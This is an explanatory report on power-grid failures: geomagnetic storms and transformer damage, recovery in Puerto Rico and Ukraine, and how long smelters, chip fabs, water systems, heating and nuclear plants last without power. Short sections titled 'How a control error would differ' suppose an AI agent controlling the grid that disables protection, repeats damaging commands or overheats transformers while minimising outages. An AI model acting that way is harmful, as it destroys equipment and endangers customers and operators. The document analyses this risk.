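Hydro-Québec, the province's power company, brought electricity south from its dams on lines about 1,000 km long. It kept the voltage steady with static compensators, devices that quickly supply or absorb reactive power. At 02:44:17 on 13 March 1989, harmonics caused one compensator's protection to trip it. Within 59 seconds, seven had tripped. Nine seconds after the seventh, the five lines from the James Bay dams began to trip. This removed 9,500 MW of the province's 21,500 MW of generation, which was more than load shedding could make up for.

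*Geomagnetic Storms and Their Impacts on the U.S. Power Grid* (Kappenman, 2010) puts the time from normal conditions to complete collapse at 92 seconds. More than six million people were without power for nine hours.

When the network split and customers disconnected during the collapse, the voltage jumped and broke down insulation in two generator transformers and a shunt reactor. It also damaged a transformer that served one of the compensators. NERC attributes this damage to the overvoltage, not to the storm's currents, so a blackout can destroy a few transformers even though it protects others from overheating.

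The US grid stayed up, and the strongest currents there came about 14 hours later. At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, staff took the generator's transformers out of service a week after the storm and found charred connections in two of the three single-phase units. In Kappenman's simulation, the current peaked at about 90 amperes per phase for less than two minutes. But the transformers were an old design in which the stray magnetic field could drive large currents around those connections. A later storm, in September 1989, may have damaged another unit of the same design at the plant.

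Other transformers survived severe heating. One at the Meadowbrook substation became hot enough to discolour its paint, and parts of its tank wall reached a calculated 400 °C. Engineers opened the transformer and found no internal damage.

### Storms since 2003

The solar flares of October and November 2003 reached historic levels, but according to the conference abstract *Impacts to Electric Power Grid Infrastructures From the Violent Sun-Earth Connection Events* (2005), the magnetic field in many places did not change unusually fast by historical standards. On 30 October a relay that was too sensitive to harmonics tripped a line in southern Sweden and caused a blackout of 20 to 50 minutes. A large transformer in the area had carried an estimated 330 amperes of direct current, with no reported damage.

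In South Africa, transformers deteriorated over a much longer period. After the storm, gas from decomposing insulation built up in their oil. NERC describes six that tripped or that the power company, Eskom, took out of service over the next year or so. Kappenman puts the total damaged or lost at 15. Inspections found small patches of burnt paper. In some transformers, corrosive oil may have worsened the damage by forming copper sulphide, which can break down insulation where a part runs hot.

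The delay makes it hard to prove that the storm caused every failure. If it did, transformers can still work after a storm and then fail months later. Their owners would then have longer to find replacements than if all the transformers had failed on one night.

The strongest geomagnetic storm since 2003 arrived on 10 May 2024. Transpower, New Zealand's grid operator, switched off some lines as a precaution, and no large blackout followed anywhere. This is encouraging, but worldwide measures of a storm's strength do not show how fast the magnetic field changed above each grid.

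Forecasts give operators some time to prepare but can be badly wrong. On 9 October 2026, US forecasters expected at most a minor storm the next day. The storm became severe, with the solar wind reaching 904 km per second, according to *Severe Geomagnetic Storm Hits Earth as Solar Wind Peaks at 904 km/s* (2026). Forecasters can see a solar eruption days before its material reaches Earth. Its effect depends largely on the direction of its magnetic field, which they learn only when the material passes satellites about 1.5 million km away. At 904 km per second, it reaches Earth about 28 minutes later. Operators can use that time to reduce the load on important lines and transformers and connect more sources of reactive power.

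### How many transformers would a great storm destroy?

Kappenman, who wrote his study at the consultancy Metatech for a US government laboratory, based his worst case on the storm of May 1921. He estimated that the magnetic field changed at almost 5,000 nanotesla per minute during that storm, about ten times the rate over Quebec in 1989. He judged that a storm like that would strike North America about once a century, and one half as intense about once in 30 years. The larger storm would make US transformers absorb more than 100,000 MVA of extra reactive power, compared with roughly 8,000 MVA in 1989. In the worst cases, more than 70% of the country's electrical service would fail.

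He then estimated how many transformers were at risk of permanent damage. For the once-in-30-years storm, he found about 216 whose exposure would exceed that of the Salem transformers in 1989. For the larger storm, he used two damage thresholds. If damage begins at 90 amperes per phase, the north-east of the country could lose generator transformers serving about 64,000 MW of power plants. If it begins at 30 amperes, near the limit he gives for the Salem design, the figure doubles to 128,000 MW. He acknowledged that these damage estimates were less certain than his estimates of where the grid would collapse.

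NERC concluded two years later that voltage collapse was much more likely than the destruction of many transformers. It expected damage mainly to transformers of certain old designs and to those already close to failure. In its report, NERC calculated how hot the metal parts of two transformers would become in a once-in-a-century storm, at two electric field strengths. The usual short-term limit for such parts is 200 °C.

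| Transformer | Peak field of 5 V/km | Peak field of 20 V/km |
|---|---|---|
| 400 MVA | Rises by 48 °C, to about 120 °C | Above 200 °C for 14 minutes |
| 750 MVA | Rises by 8 °C | Reaches 130 °C |

NERC and Kappenman disagreed partly about how far south a severe storm would reach. NERC expected 20 V/km on resistive ground and 5 V/km on conductive ground, but only north of about 50 degrees of geomagnetic latitude (latitude measured from the magnetic equator). South of that line it expected a tenth as much. Kappenman centred his storm on 50 degrees, where it covered the densest part of the US high-voltage grid, and also tried 45. He argued that the disturbed region spreads towards the equator as a storm grows. A shift of a few degrees would therefore expose many more transformers.

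Kappenman treats a transformer as at risk as soon as its current passes a set level, while NERC calculates its temperature over time. For transformers in good condition, most tests support NERC's view. Hydro-Québec fed 75 amperes of direct current into a 370 MVA single-phase unit for an hour, and the hottest part it measured ended up 52 °C hotter than the oil. The Finnish grid operator Fingrid raised the current in the earth connection of 400 MVA transformers to 200 amperes without damaging them. Japanese engineers tested large-scale models at the equivalent of 400 to 600 amperes per phase, and the hottest parts reached about 110 °C after half an hour.

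These tests covered only a few designs and do not establish how an old transformer with damp or brittle insulation would behave at full load. Kappenman interprets the Hydro-Québec test differently, noting that the plates heated sharply within three minutes and that the engineers measured only places that were easy to reach. NERC's own result for the 400 MVA transformer is also consistent with serious damage in northern regions with resistive ground, if the voltage does not collapse.

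Kappenman's prediction that the grid would collapse quickly weakens his case that the storm would destroy many transformers. He calculated the areas that would black out using a two-minute window at the storm's peak. In two minutes, plates with a five-minute time constant would reach only a third of their final temperature rise. That might still be too much at the highest currents in his simulation, around 1,800 amperes per phase, but many of the transformers he counted would lose power before they overheated. His counts are therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. Other engineers also could not fully check his method because parts of it were proprietary.

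US regulators have since required grid companies to prepare for both dangers. FERC's *Reliability Standards for Geomagnetic Disturbances* (2013) ordered NERC to write rules in two stages, starting with operating procedures. The rules for operating procedures reached the proposal stage in January 2014, according to Power Magazine's *FERC Seeks Comments on Proposed Geomagnetic Disturbance Standard*.

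A later planning standard, TPL-007, requires companies to study a once-in-a-century storm with a field of 8 V/km at high latitudes on ground like Quebec's. The field falls to about 2.4 V/km at 50 degrees of geomagnetic latitude. Companies must study heating in any transformer that would carry at least 75 amperes of storm-induced current per phase. This threshold lies between Kappenman's two, but it is a trigger for further study and not an estimate of where damage begins. Because the 8 V/km is an average over a wide area, a later version of the standard added a case of 12 V/km for local peaks.

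A study in *AGU Advances* found widespread potential for grid failure on the US East Coast in a once-in-250-years storm, according to a CNN report quoted in Slashdot's *Where a Massive Solar Storm Could Take Down the US Power Grid* (2026). Such a failure could still be reversible, as most of Quebec's outage was.

### How a control error would differ

A grid must be able to survive the loss of any single element, but a geomagnetic storm or a shared control error can disable many elements before operators have time to respond.

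A severe geomagnetic storm could exhaust shared spares. Kappenman calculated that such a storm could destroy more of the largest transformers than the world's factories made in a year. From New England to Pennsylvania, generator transformers made up about a third of the transformer capacity he considered at risk, and STEP, the industry's programme for sharing spares, did not cover them at the time.

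A geomagnetic storm leaves relay settings unchanged and protection switched on. The harmonics it causes may make some relays malfunction, but others can still disconnect a transformer when its insulation fails. A control error, however, could disable that protection on many transformers before anything else goes wrong. It could also repeat a harmful command, such as re-energising a damaged transformer until the fault spreads. Out-of-phase closing causes damage almost immediately, so a voltage collapse would come too late to prevent it.

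A storm is worse in other ways. Nobody can stop it, and it can affect a whole continent, whereas a control error affects only the equipment that the system commands.

An agent could also make a storm more destructive using only commands that look normal. If its goal were to minimize outages, with no limit on heat inside transformers, it might use every source of reactive power to hold up the voltage, which would keep vulnerable transformers saturated for longer. Human operators face the same choice between cutting off customers for a few hours and risking equipment that could take years to replace.

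## Months-long outages after physical destruction

When a disaster breaks equipment in thousands of places, recovery depends on more than the lead time for new transformers. Crews also have to find the damage, reach it and repair it in sequence, and someone has to pay them. These delays can add up to months, as in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria and Ukraine since October 2022.

### Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria

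Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and left the whole island without power. Hurricane Irma had cut off 70% of customers two weeks earlier, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Puerto Rico—Status of Electric Power Recovery* (2018). The island had 2,400 miles of transmission lines, which carry power between regions, and 30,000 miles of distribution lines, which deliver it to customers. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, which led the federal repairs, reported in its fact sheet *Six months after hurricane, the Corps provides update* that the two storms damaged about 80% of this grid.

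Most of the loss was in poles and wires, not large transformers. In the first six months, the Corps received 46,185 poles and 3,748 miles of wire. Nestel (2018) reported on 11 February that generation was back to 90.8%, but only 75% of customers had power. Almost two-thirds of the island's generating capacity is in the south, while most of its people live in the north, according to the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. The hurricane damaged many of the long lines between the two regions.

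Until January 2018, the Puerto Rico Electric Power Authority (PREPA), the island's public utility, could not estimate how many customers had power. *2017 Hurricane Season* (2019), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives PREPA's daily figures from then on. The figures exclude buildings too badly damaged to reconnect safely.

| Date in 2018 | Customers with power |
|---|---|
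| 3 January | 58% |
| 31 January | 71% |
| 28 February | 88% |
| 31 March | 95% |
| 30 April | 98% |
| 31 May | 99% |
| August | All |

PREPA had about 1.5 million customers, so the outages from 3 January onward add up to roughly 720 million customer-hours. If the share with power rose steadily from zero to 58% over the 105 days before that, the outages in that period would add another 2.7 billion, for a total of about 3.4 billion, or an average of 94 days per customer. The 2.7 billion figure is a guess, but as long as the share never fell, the total must be between 2.3 and 4.5 billion.

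The blackout lasted 11 months, but the typical customer got power back much sooner. Reconnecting the last 5% of customers took more than four months, a period that accounted for less than 2% of the lost customer-hours.

### What held up the repairs

GAO listed but did not rank the four causes of delay that came up most often in documents and officials' accounts: logistics, a shortage of materials, an insolvent utility with a grid in poor condition, and a federal role that nobody had planned for.

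Before the storms, the utility, PREPA, was about $9 billion in debt and had cancelled its tree-trimming programme. Federal officials said the cancellation contributed to the destruction of the lines.

Crews were slow to arrive. Ten days after the hurricane, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) put the Corps in charge of federal repairs to the grid. The Corps had never led such work in a domestic disaster and had no contract ready for it. It brought in line workers under an existing contract, and then a legal challenge to one of its contracts delayed further hiring. PREPA did not formally ask mainland utilities for help until 31 October, almost six weeks after the hurricane. Two people from the industry arrived on 3 November and began assessing the damage. Management teams followed in December, and more crews and equipment in January.

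Materials were scarce because utilities in Texas and Florida were repairing hurricane damage at the same time. Puerto Rico had few if any stockpiles, and some of its equipment was not standard on the mainland and had to be specially ordered. The Corps also had to follow federal purchasing rules, which made its purchasing slower than a utility's.

Access caused a shorter delay at first. The port of San Juan reopened for daylight operations after three days, though all ports and airports had limited capacity for about a week. Access became a bigger problem near the end, when much of the remaining work was in the mountains. Crews often needed a helicopter to reach the sites, according to a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2018). Rain and high winds also slowed them, a Corps spokesman told E&E News in *Puerto Rico’s grid recovery, by the numbers*.

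The shortage of crews seems to have slowed restoration a great deal. In February, when the number of line workers peaked, the share of customers with power rose by 0.63 percentage points a day, compared with an average of 0.55 over the first 105 days, even though the easiest repairs had presumably come first. More materials were probably arriving by February too, so it is unclear how much of the increase was due to the extra workers.

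Many of the repairs were temporary or partial, according to GAO's *Puerto Rico Electricity Grid Recovery* (2019). The grid is still fragile, and GAO reported in 2026 that it had shut down completely for almost two days in April 2025. WSB-TV reports that plants growing into the lines cause about half of the island's outages.

### How many people died

WSB-TV reports an estimated 2,975 deaths after the hurricane, while NOTUS's *Puerto Rico Is Still Waiting on Billions in Aid* gives "as many as 4,645".

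Researchers at George Washington University arrived at the lower figure by comparing registered deaths from September 2017 to February 2018 with the number expected without the hurricane, after allowing for people who had left the island. Their 95% confidence interval was 2,658 to 3,290.

The higher figure, 4,645, comes from a Harvard-led survey of 3,299 households about deaths between the hurricane and the end of 2017. Because the sample was small, the confidence interval runs from 793 to 8,498, which is wide enough to make the two studies compatible. The estimate is the midpoint of that range, not an upper limit. Both studies estimated excess deaths from all causes, including injuries and interrupted medical care, so neither shows how many people the blackout killed.

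### Ukraine since October 2022

Russia began systematically striking Ukraine's power system in October 2022. It first targeted high-voltage substations, whose transformers are slow to replace, then turned to power plants in spring 2024, according to 虎嗅网's *战火中遭受重创的乌克兰能源设施及其教训* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that the war had damaged about half of the large substations by 2024, according to 112.ua's *IEA Predicts the Toughest Test for Ukraine's Energy Sector*.

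A reliable count of destroyed transformers is hard to find. Carr, Meissner and Mikhnych warn in *Electricity and gas supply in Ukraine* (2025) that Ukraine restricts official data and that the state of its transformers is unclear. Figures for generating capacity are better, but they come from different sources and may not count exactly the same plants.

| Date | Available generating capacity |
|---|---|
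| Before the 2022 invasion | About 38 GW |
| After the first year of war | About 19 GW |
| After the strikes of spring 2024 | About 12 GW |
| Before winter 2025–26 | 17.6 GW |
| Mid-January 2026 | About 11 GW |
| After winter 2025–26 | Under 10 GW |

The figures up to autumn 2025 come from the IEA, and the January 2026 figure comes from its *Energy System Resilience*. *Ukraine’s Energy System Survived Winter, but the Political Risks Are Still Ahead* attributes the last figure to the energy minister. Some of the lost capacity is in plants that Russia occupies, including the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, and is not necessarily broken.

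Ukrainian households had 1,951 hours of outages in 2025, about 22% of the year. In January 2026, some areas, including Kyiv, had no power for 17 hours or more a day. Demand had reached 18 GW, of which the grid's own plants could supply about 61%.

Operators managed the shortage with rolling blackouts, disconnecting districts in turn. If all customers had shared a 7 GW shortage equally, each would have lost power for about nine hours a day. But hospitals, water pumps and other essential services need a constant supply. If these used 6 GW, 5 GW would have been left for the other 12 GW of demand, and each district would have lost power for 14 hours a day. Damage to local lines and substations can make the cuts longer.

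Ukraine reduced the shortage by importing electricity from the European Union. Imports are limited to 2 GW, which would have left a gap of 5 GW in January. If that gap had lasted all day, Ukraine would have lost 120 GWh a day, and in just over two days its losses would have exceeded the roughly 250 GWh that Spain lost in its 2025 blackout. The actual daily loss was probably lower because demand falls at night.

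The strikes have continued. *Ukraine races to secure energy supplies ahead of winter* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports Ukraine's president as saying that Russia attacked energy sites 76 times in one week of October 2026, and that one night's attacks cut off at least 550,000 families. At the start of September, Ukraine had completed only 47% of its plans to protect essential services for the winter, according to *Russia keeps striking Ukraine’s energy system* (Helme, 2026).

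### Keeping a damaged grid running

Between spring 2024 and autumn 2025, Ukraine recovered more than 5 GW of capacity while Russia was still attacking. The IEA credits the energy companies' own repair crews, who could start at once, and spare parts already on site. It recommends standard designs, so that parts from one site or country fit another, and agreements on foreign aid made before a crisis. Ukraine had to change its laws during the war to speed up emergency purchases and distribute donated equipment.

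Crews also used mobile transformers and makeshift repairs to bring damaged substations back into service, according to 虎嗅网. DTEK, Ukraine's largest private energy company, installed 200 MW of batteries at six sites in six months, though planning had begun years earlier. The batteries can run at full power for two hours, long enough to help with the evening peak but not to replace a power station. By July 2026 Ukraine also had about 1.8 GW of small gas-fired plants and 7.3 GW of solar panels, according to DiXi Group's *Russian War Against Ukraine* (2026). Solar panels produce little in winter, when the shortage is worst.

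Electricity imports were steadier but small. DiXi Group, a Ukrainian think tank, puts them at 414,700 MWh in November 2025, an average of about 0.6 GW.

Large power plants take longer to repair. DTEK says it has restored the vast majority of its damaged assets after more than 220 strikes on its plants, according to USUBC's *DTEK Completes $651 Million in Wartime Energy Repairs* (2026). The US Defense Intelligence Agency estimates that Ukraine will need at least a year to repair its damaged high-capacity plants, according to Sputnik's *Ukraine Needs At Least One Year to Repair High-Capacity Power Plants* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in making the damage look lasting, but it attributes the estimate to a report by a US inspector general.

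### Why repairs queue

For one broken item, the time to recover is roughly

T = T_find + max(T_parts, T_crew, T_access, T_money) + T_repair.

The four waits in brackets can run at the same time, so the longest one determines the total delay. Reopening Puerto Rico's ports within days was not enough to restore power, because the island was still short of crews and materials.

When many items break together, they also have to wait for one another. If N repairs take w days each and there are c crews, the last repair is finished after about

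N w / c days.

If each repair takes one crew five days, 20 crews would need 250 days to complete a thousand repairs. A hundred crews could finish in 50 days if they had enough parts. If parts arrived for only eight repairs a day, the work would take 125 days and 60 of the crews would be idle.

The order of repairs changes the average wait but not the longest. Suppose a tenth of the thousand repairs would restore half the customers. If the 20 crews did these first, half the customers would have power after 25 days, and the average wait would be 75 days, compared with about 125 in a random order. Either way, the last customer would wait 250 days. Prioritizing repairs this way would therefore produce a long tail like Puerto Rico's even if every site were equally easy to reach.

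The US Virgin Islands restored power faster, in about five months, even though the same two hurricanes damaged more than 90% of the overhead power lines there and the local utility was also insolvent. The utility had only 55,000 customers and far fewer miles of line to repair.

In Ukraine, new strikes keep adding to the repair backlog. Russia sometimes hits the same site twice in quick succession, which also endangers the repair crews. The backlog grows when strikes destroy equipment faster than crews can restore it, however well they work. This happened in the winter of 2025–26, when capacity fell from 17.6 GW to under 10 GW.

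### How a control error would differ

An agent's mistaken command would probably damage far fewer items than a hurricane, because it can overload a transformer or wreck a generator but not blow down thousands of poles. It also would not block roads, close ports or destroy repair workers' homes, so neighbouring utilities could usually send crews within days, and the owner could start ordering parts almost at once.

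Utilities keep poles and wire in stock, but a large transformer usually takes more than two years to arrive. An error that destroyed ten of them might leave their substations short of equipment for longer than Puerto Rico's blackout lasted, even if rerouting restored power to nearly everyone within a day. Any remaining power shortage would probably cause rolling blackouts like Ukraine's, but on a smaller scale.

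If the error had also disabled the control system, staff might have to switch districts on and off by hand. If the owner put the same agent back in control of the repaired equipment without finding the cause, the agent could break it again.

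## How long plants and services survive without power

A blackout that leaves the grid's own machinery intact can still destroy equipment that belongs to its customers. Metal sets solid in smelters, water pipes freeze and burst, and nuclear plants can lose the pumps that cool their fuel. How long each of them lasts depends on something it has stored, such as heat, water, battery charge or diesel fuel. When the power fails the store runs down, and damage begins once it falls below a threshold. If it drains at a steady rate, the coping time is

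t = usable store / rate of loss.

Take one of the cells in which a smelter makes aluminium. It is a steel box lined with carbon, holding molten aluminium under a bath of molten salt at about 960 °C. An electric current separates the metal from its oxide and also keeps the cell hot. Suppose the cell contains 20 tonnes of metal and 10 tonnes of bath, and loses heat at 0.6 MW, or 0.6 megajoules (MJ) per second. Cooling by 60 °C releases about 2,500 MJ, and the bath gives up another 5,000 MJ as it freezes. The cell is therefore frozen after

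7,500 MJ / 0.6 MW = 12,500 seconds,

or about three and a half hours.

This is only a first estimate, because the rate of loss can change. Hot objects cool more slowly as they approach the temperature of their surroundings. Staff can switch off nonessential equipment or bring in more fuel. Many sites also depend on several stores at once, and a plant with a week of diesel will still fail within minutes if the battery that starts its generator is flat.

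### Aluminium smelters

Industry experience roughly agrees with the calculation. *Alba Reduction Line 1 Outage and Recovery*, a paper on a power failure at Aluminium Bahrain, gives about two hours as the longest manageable outage. After four to six hours without power, cells become much more likely to freeze.

Solid bath barely conducts electricity, so staff cannot restart a frozen cell just by switching the current back on. The carbon lining also cracks as it cools, and molten metal can leak through the cracks when the cell restarts. Crews have to dig out the frozen material, inspect each lining and replace the damaged ones. A smelter connects its cells in series, in long rows called potlines, so a power failure stops hundreds of them together. *Potline turnaround*, from the trade site AlCircle, puts the restart time after an uncontrolled freeze at six to twelve months and the cost of replacing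 a potline at around $100 million. Even a controlled shutdown shortens the life of a lining by 100 to 400 days, from a normal life of 1,700 to 3,000 days.

On 1 December 2016, a transmission fault in Victoria, Australia, cut power to Alcoa's Portland smelter for about five and a half hours, according to Mining Weekly's *Power outage shuts potline at Alcoa's Portland smelter*. One of the smelter's two potlines stopped, and the other became unstable. AlCircle's *AWAC aluminium production drops 5% in 2016* reported that output fell from nearly 85% of capacity to about 21%. The smelter was back to its former output by October 2017, according to Engineering News' *Portland back to full capacity*.

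If output recovered steadily over those ten months, Portland lost about 95,000 tonnes of aluminium. It would have made only about 190 tonnes during the outage, so the frozen cells multiplied the loss by about 500. Some of the delay was commercial, because the smelter was already struggling and Alcoa began the restart only in January, when it reached a deal with the state and federal governments.

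Even an undamaged grid usually takes longer to restart than a smelter can go without power. A smelter of Portland's size also needs nearly 500 MW, far more than a small island of restored grid can supply. In Spain, the blackout of April 2025 disrupted the San Ciprián smelter while Alcoa and its partner were restarting it after a long closure. The companies then postponed further work until the government could reassure them about the grid. *Alcoa sees up to $110 million loss as Spain smelter restart delayed* reports that the restart slipped to mid-2026, though the expected loss in its title covers the smelter's whole year, not just the blackout.

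In October 2025 an electrical equipment failure cut power to a potline at the Grundartangi smelter in Iceland and stopped it. S&P Global reported an estimate that two-thirds of the plant's production would be lost for 11 to 12 months. Replacement transformers were not due until late 2026 because data centres were buying so many (Daly, *Century's Iceland aluminum smelter to return sooner than expected*). The owner nevertheless began restarting the potline in April 2026 and expected to be close to full production by the end of July (Arnoldi, 2026, *Century Aluminum restarts two-thirds of Iceland-based aluminium smelter*).

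The Al Taweelah smelter in Abu Dhabi lost power in an Iranian missile and drone attack on 28 March 2026, and metal solidified in its potlines (SMM, *EGA Al Taweelah Smelter to Take Up to 12 Months*, 2026). The potlines contain 1,262 cells (MEED, *EGA restarts potline at Al-Taweelah smelter*, 2026). The owner said it would have to restore them one by one, which could take up to a year (The National, *EGA declares force majeure for certain products after Taweelah plant hit*, 2026). The restoration was expected to cost about $400 million and was 25% complete in late August (Rahman, *EGA's Al Taweelah smelter restoration works reach 25% after Iran strike damage*, 2026). By 1 December it was 75% complete and the first potline had restarted, with full production due in the first quarter of 2027 (Jain, *EGA restarts first Al Taweelah potline as smelter restoration reaches 75%*, 2026). The attack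 also damaged the site directly, so the cost and delay are not all due to the loss of power.

Grid operators sometimes pay smelters to switch off for about an hour when electricity is short. The same shutdown can wreck a smelter if it lasts five hours, and operators would not see the danger in measurements of the grid's voltage and frequency. An agent that controlled load shedding would need to know how long each large customer could safely go without power.

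### Glass, steel and chips

Glass furnaces may run for more than ten years without stopping. Most burn gas, but their fans, controls and cooling pumps need electricity. A large furnace holds hundreds of tonnes of molten glass and cools slowly, so staff usually have many hours to restore some heat. Glass in the narrow channels that feed the machines solidifies sooner. If the whole furnace cools, its brick lining can crack, and a rebuild takes months.

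In steelmaking, the effect of a power failure depends on the furnace. An electric arc furnace melts scrap in batches of about an hour, so a power failure may spoil one batch but leave the furnace usable. In August 2026 a turbine tripped at the power station that supplies Algoma Steel in Ontario, and the company halted its arc furnace. It had resumed production by 2 September under a temporary arrangement with the grid operator, while the turbine was still out of service, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *Algoma resumes electric arc furnace production after unplanned power outage* (2026).

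A blast furnace is harder to stop because it always contains molten iron. Its walls can burn through in minutes without cooling water, so steelworks keep emergency water tanks and pumps that do not need the grid. If the blast of hot air stops, the furnace cools over days and the iron at the bottom may solidify.

Chip factories can tolerate almost no interruption in power. A silicon wafer spends two or three months going through hundreds of steps, many of them in a vacuum or at a precisely controlled temperature. In December 2010, a voltage dip lasting about 0.07 seconds stopped equipment at a Toshiba memory-chip plant in Japan, and the company expected to ship up to a fifth fewer chips for two months.

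Samsung had time to prepare its plant in Austin, Texas, for a power cut in February 2021, according to a company executive quoted in ChannelNews' *Texas Power and Water Outages Cost Samsung Over $347 Million*. The outage still affected about 71,000 wafers and cost between $270 million and $360 million, according to DCD's *Samsung foundry Texas shutdown cost $360m, Pyeongtaek fab expansion coming soon*. Power returned on 20 February, but output was not close to normal until late March, as KVUE's *Samsung's Austin semiconductor back in action after February freeze* reported. NXP, another chipmaker in Austin, lost all its utilities and had to shut both its plants completely for the first time in its more than 30 years there.

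### Water and sewage

Most water systems pump treated water into raised tanks, and gravity carries it from there to customers. Taps therefore keep running for a while after the pumps stop. Tanks that hold a normal day's use last 24 hours, but only eight if leaks triple the flow.

Pressure in water pipes normally keeps dirt out. When it drops, groundwater can seep in through cracks and loose joints, so US utilities generally tell customers to boil their water once pressure falls below about 20 pounds per square inch. After the pumps restart, crews have to refill the pipes slowly, since a surge can burst more of them. They then flush out the dirty water and test samples for bacteria, with the test taking about a day.

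In Texas in February 2021, the cold and the power cuts each made the other's effects worse. Outages stopped pumps and treatment plants while pipes were freezing and bursting in unheated homes. Many residents also left their taps dripping to keep the pipes from freezing. By 19 February, about 1,200 water systems had reported problems, which affected more than 14 million people, roughly half the state's population. Austin's largest treatment plant lost power on 17 February, and the whole city had to boil its water until 23 February, four days after the grid emergency ended.

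Burst pipes delay recovery because leaks drain the tanks as fast as the pumps can fill them. Crews must find the leaks and shut off the water, often in empty buildings, before pressure can return. The storm also froze equipment in Jackson, Mississippi, where the water system was already in poor condition. Residents had to boil their water for about a month.

Sewage systems rely on empty space as a buffer, and it fills up when the pumps stop. Sewage usually flows downhill to pumping stations, and a station without a generator may overflow within an hour or two, or sooner in heavy rain. New York City released roughly 490 million gallons of untreated sewage during the 2003 blackout. The pumps normally survive, but their motors may need repair if the station itself floods.

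### Heating

A building without heat cools quickly at first and then more slowly. If the temperature is T_in when the heating stops and T_out outdoors, the building reaches a lower temperature T* after

t = τ ln[(T_in − T_out) / (T* − T_out)],

where the time constant τ is longer for heavy, well-insulated buildings. Suppose it is 20 °C indoors and −15 °C outside. A light house with a time constant of 30 hours falls to 5 °C in about 17 hours and to freezing in about 25. A concrete apartment block with a time constant of 100 hours takes 56 and 85 hours. These are averages for the whole building, and pipes in stairwells, basements and outer walls can freeze much earlier. Water expands by about 9% when it freezes, which can split pipes and radiators.

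District heating supplies many buildings with hot water from a central plant. Electric pumps circulate the water. If they stop, small, exposed pipes freeze first, while large buried mains may stay warm for days. Crews can prevent bursts and keep the outage reversible by draining the pipes, but they have to reach each building in time, and later refill its system and let out the trapped air.

In Alchevsk, an industrial city in eastern Ukraine, a heating main burst during severe frost on 22 January 2006. About 60,000 people, roughly half the population, lost their heating, although the power stayed on. Water froze in many buildings before anyone drained it, causing far more damage than the original fault. The authorities evacuated children while crews from across the country spent weeks replacing split pipes and radiators.

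On 9 January 2026, Russian strikes cut off heating to about 6,000 apartment buildings in Kyiv, around half of those in the city. Crews drained some systems to protect them, and most of the buildings had heat again within days. Another attack on 20 January cut off more than 5,600, many of them for the second time. Far more buildings lost heat than in Alchevsk, but most recovered sooner because their pipes were still usable.

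### Why a nuclear reactor needs power after it shuts down

Shutting down a reactor stops the chain reaction almost at once, but the radioactive atoms it has produced go on decaying and giving off heat. For a reactor that ran at power P₀ for T seconds, a common approximation for this decay heat t seconds after shutdown is

P(t) ≈ 0.066 P₀ [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)].

The table applies this to a reactor that produced 3,000 MW of heat for a year. The last column shows how long the decay heat would take to boil away 100 tonnes of water already at boiling point.

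| Time since shutdown | Decay heat | Time to boil away 100 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 32 MW | 2 hours |
| 1 day | 14 MW | 4.5 hours |
| 1 year | 0.8 MW | 3 days |
| 4 years | 0.2 MW | 13 days |

If the water level drops below the top of the fuel, the exposed part overheats. Its metal cladding reacts with steam, which produces hydrogen and more heat, and the fuel can eventually melt. Used fuel in storage pools also needs cooling, but the pools usually hold far more water per megawatt of heat.

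When a nuclear plant loses grid power, emergency diesel generators start within seconds, and the site typically holds about a week of fuel for them. If they fail too, the plant is in a station blackout. Batteries then run instruments and valves for several hours, but they are too small for the main cooling pumps. Many reactors also have a pump driven by steam from the reactor. The last resort is portable generators and pumps.

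Since 1988, US rules have required nuclear plants to show they can survive a station blackout for a set time, usually four or eight hours. After the Fukushima accident, regulators in many countries also required portable equipment, stored where a single disaster is unlikely to destroy it all. Some newer designs, such as Westinghouse's AP1000, can cool the reactor for 72 hours using gravity and natural circulation instead of pumps.

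### Fukushima, March 2011

An earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan at 14:46 on 11 March 2011. Reactors 1, 2 and 3, the only ones running, shut down as designed, and the diesel generators started. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded nearly all the generators, along with switchgear and many of the batteries.

Reactor 1 lost almost all cooling at once, and its fuel began to melt that evening. Reactor 3 still had working batteries, and its steam-driven pumps kept it cool until the early hours of 13 March. At reactor 2, a steam-driven pump kept running until 14 March, nearly three days after the tsunami, without battery power to control it. Fuel in reactors 2 and 3 melted within hours of losing this cooling. Hydrogen explosions and radiation repeatedly interrupted the crews who were laying cables and hoses.

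The Fukushima Daiichi plant went without outside power for more than a week. Even a quick repair to the grid connection would not have been enough, because the tsunami had destroyed the switchgear that distributed power inside the plant. One air-cooled diesel generator, at reactor 6, survived, and staff used it to keep reactors 5 and 6 safe. Japan expects the cleanup to take 30 to 40 years.

### Zaporizhzhia, 2022 to 2026

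The Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, Europe's largest nuclear plant, has been under Russian military control since March 2022. It had ten outside power lines before the war, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Zaporizhia NPP still without back-up power*, but by late 2026 it depended on one. The plant lost all outside power for the twelfth time in December 2025 and for the 28th time in November 2026.

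| Start of outage | Time without outside power |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | More than 3.5 hours |
| 23 September 2025 | One month |
| 13 December 2025 | More than 2 hours |
| 20 August 2026 | At least 18 days |
| 25 November 2026 | Nearly 11 days |

*Update 300* (2025) and *Update 333* from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, report the two short outages. Nuclear Engineering International's *Power restored to ZNPP* describes the month-long one, which was the plant's longest at the time, according to *Major outage ended at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant* (2025). The August figure is a minimum based on Katola's *Russia burns occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant's last-resort generators as everyday power* (2026), which reported that the outage was still under way on 7 September. The plant also lost outside power in early November 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Plant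 Relying on Generators Again After Losing Internal Power Supply* (2026).

None of these outages damaged nuclear fuel, partly because the diesel generators worked. When the last line failed on 25 November, four of the plant's 19 generators started automatically. Staff then shut down two of them and the site's heating to save diesel. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reports that they also stopped all the reactors' heat-removal pumps, planning to run them only occasionally as the water slowly warmed. The IAEA estimated that the remaining diesel would last more than ten days with two generators running. With four running at the same load, it would have lasted about half as long.

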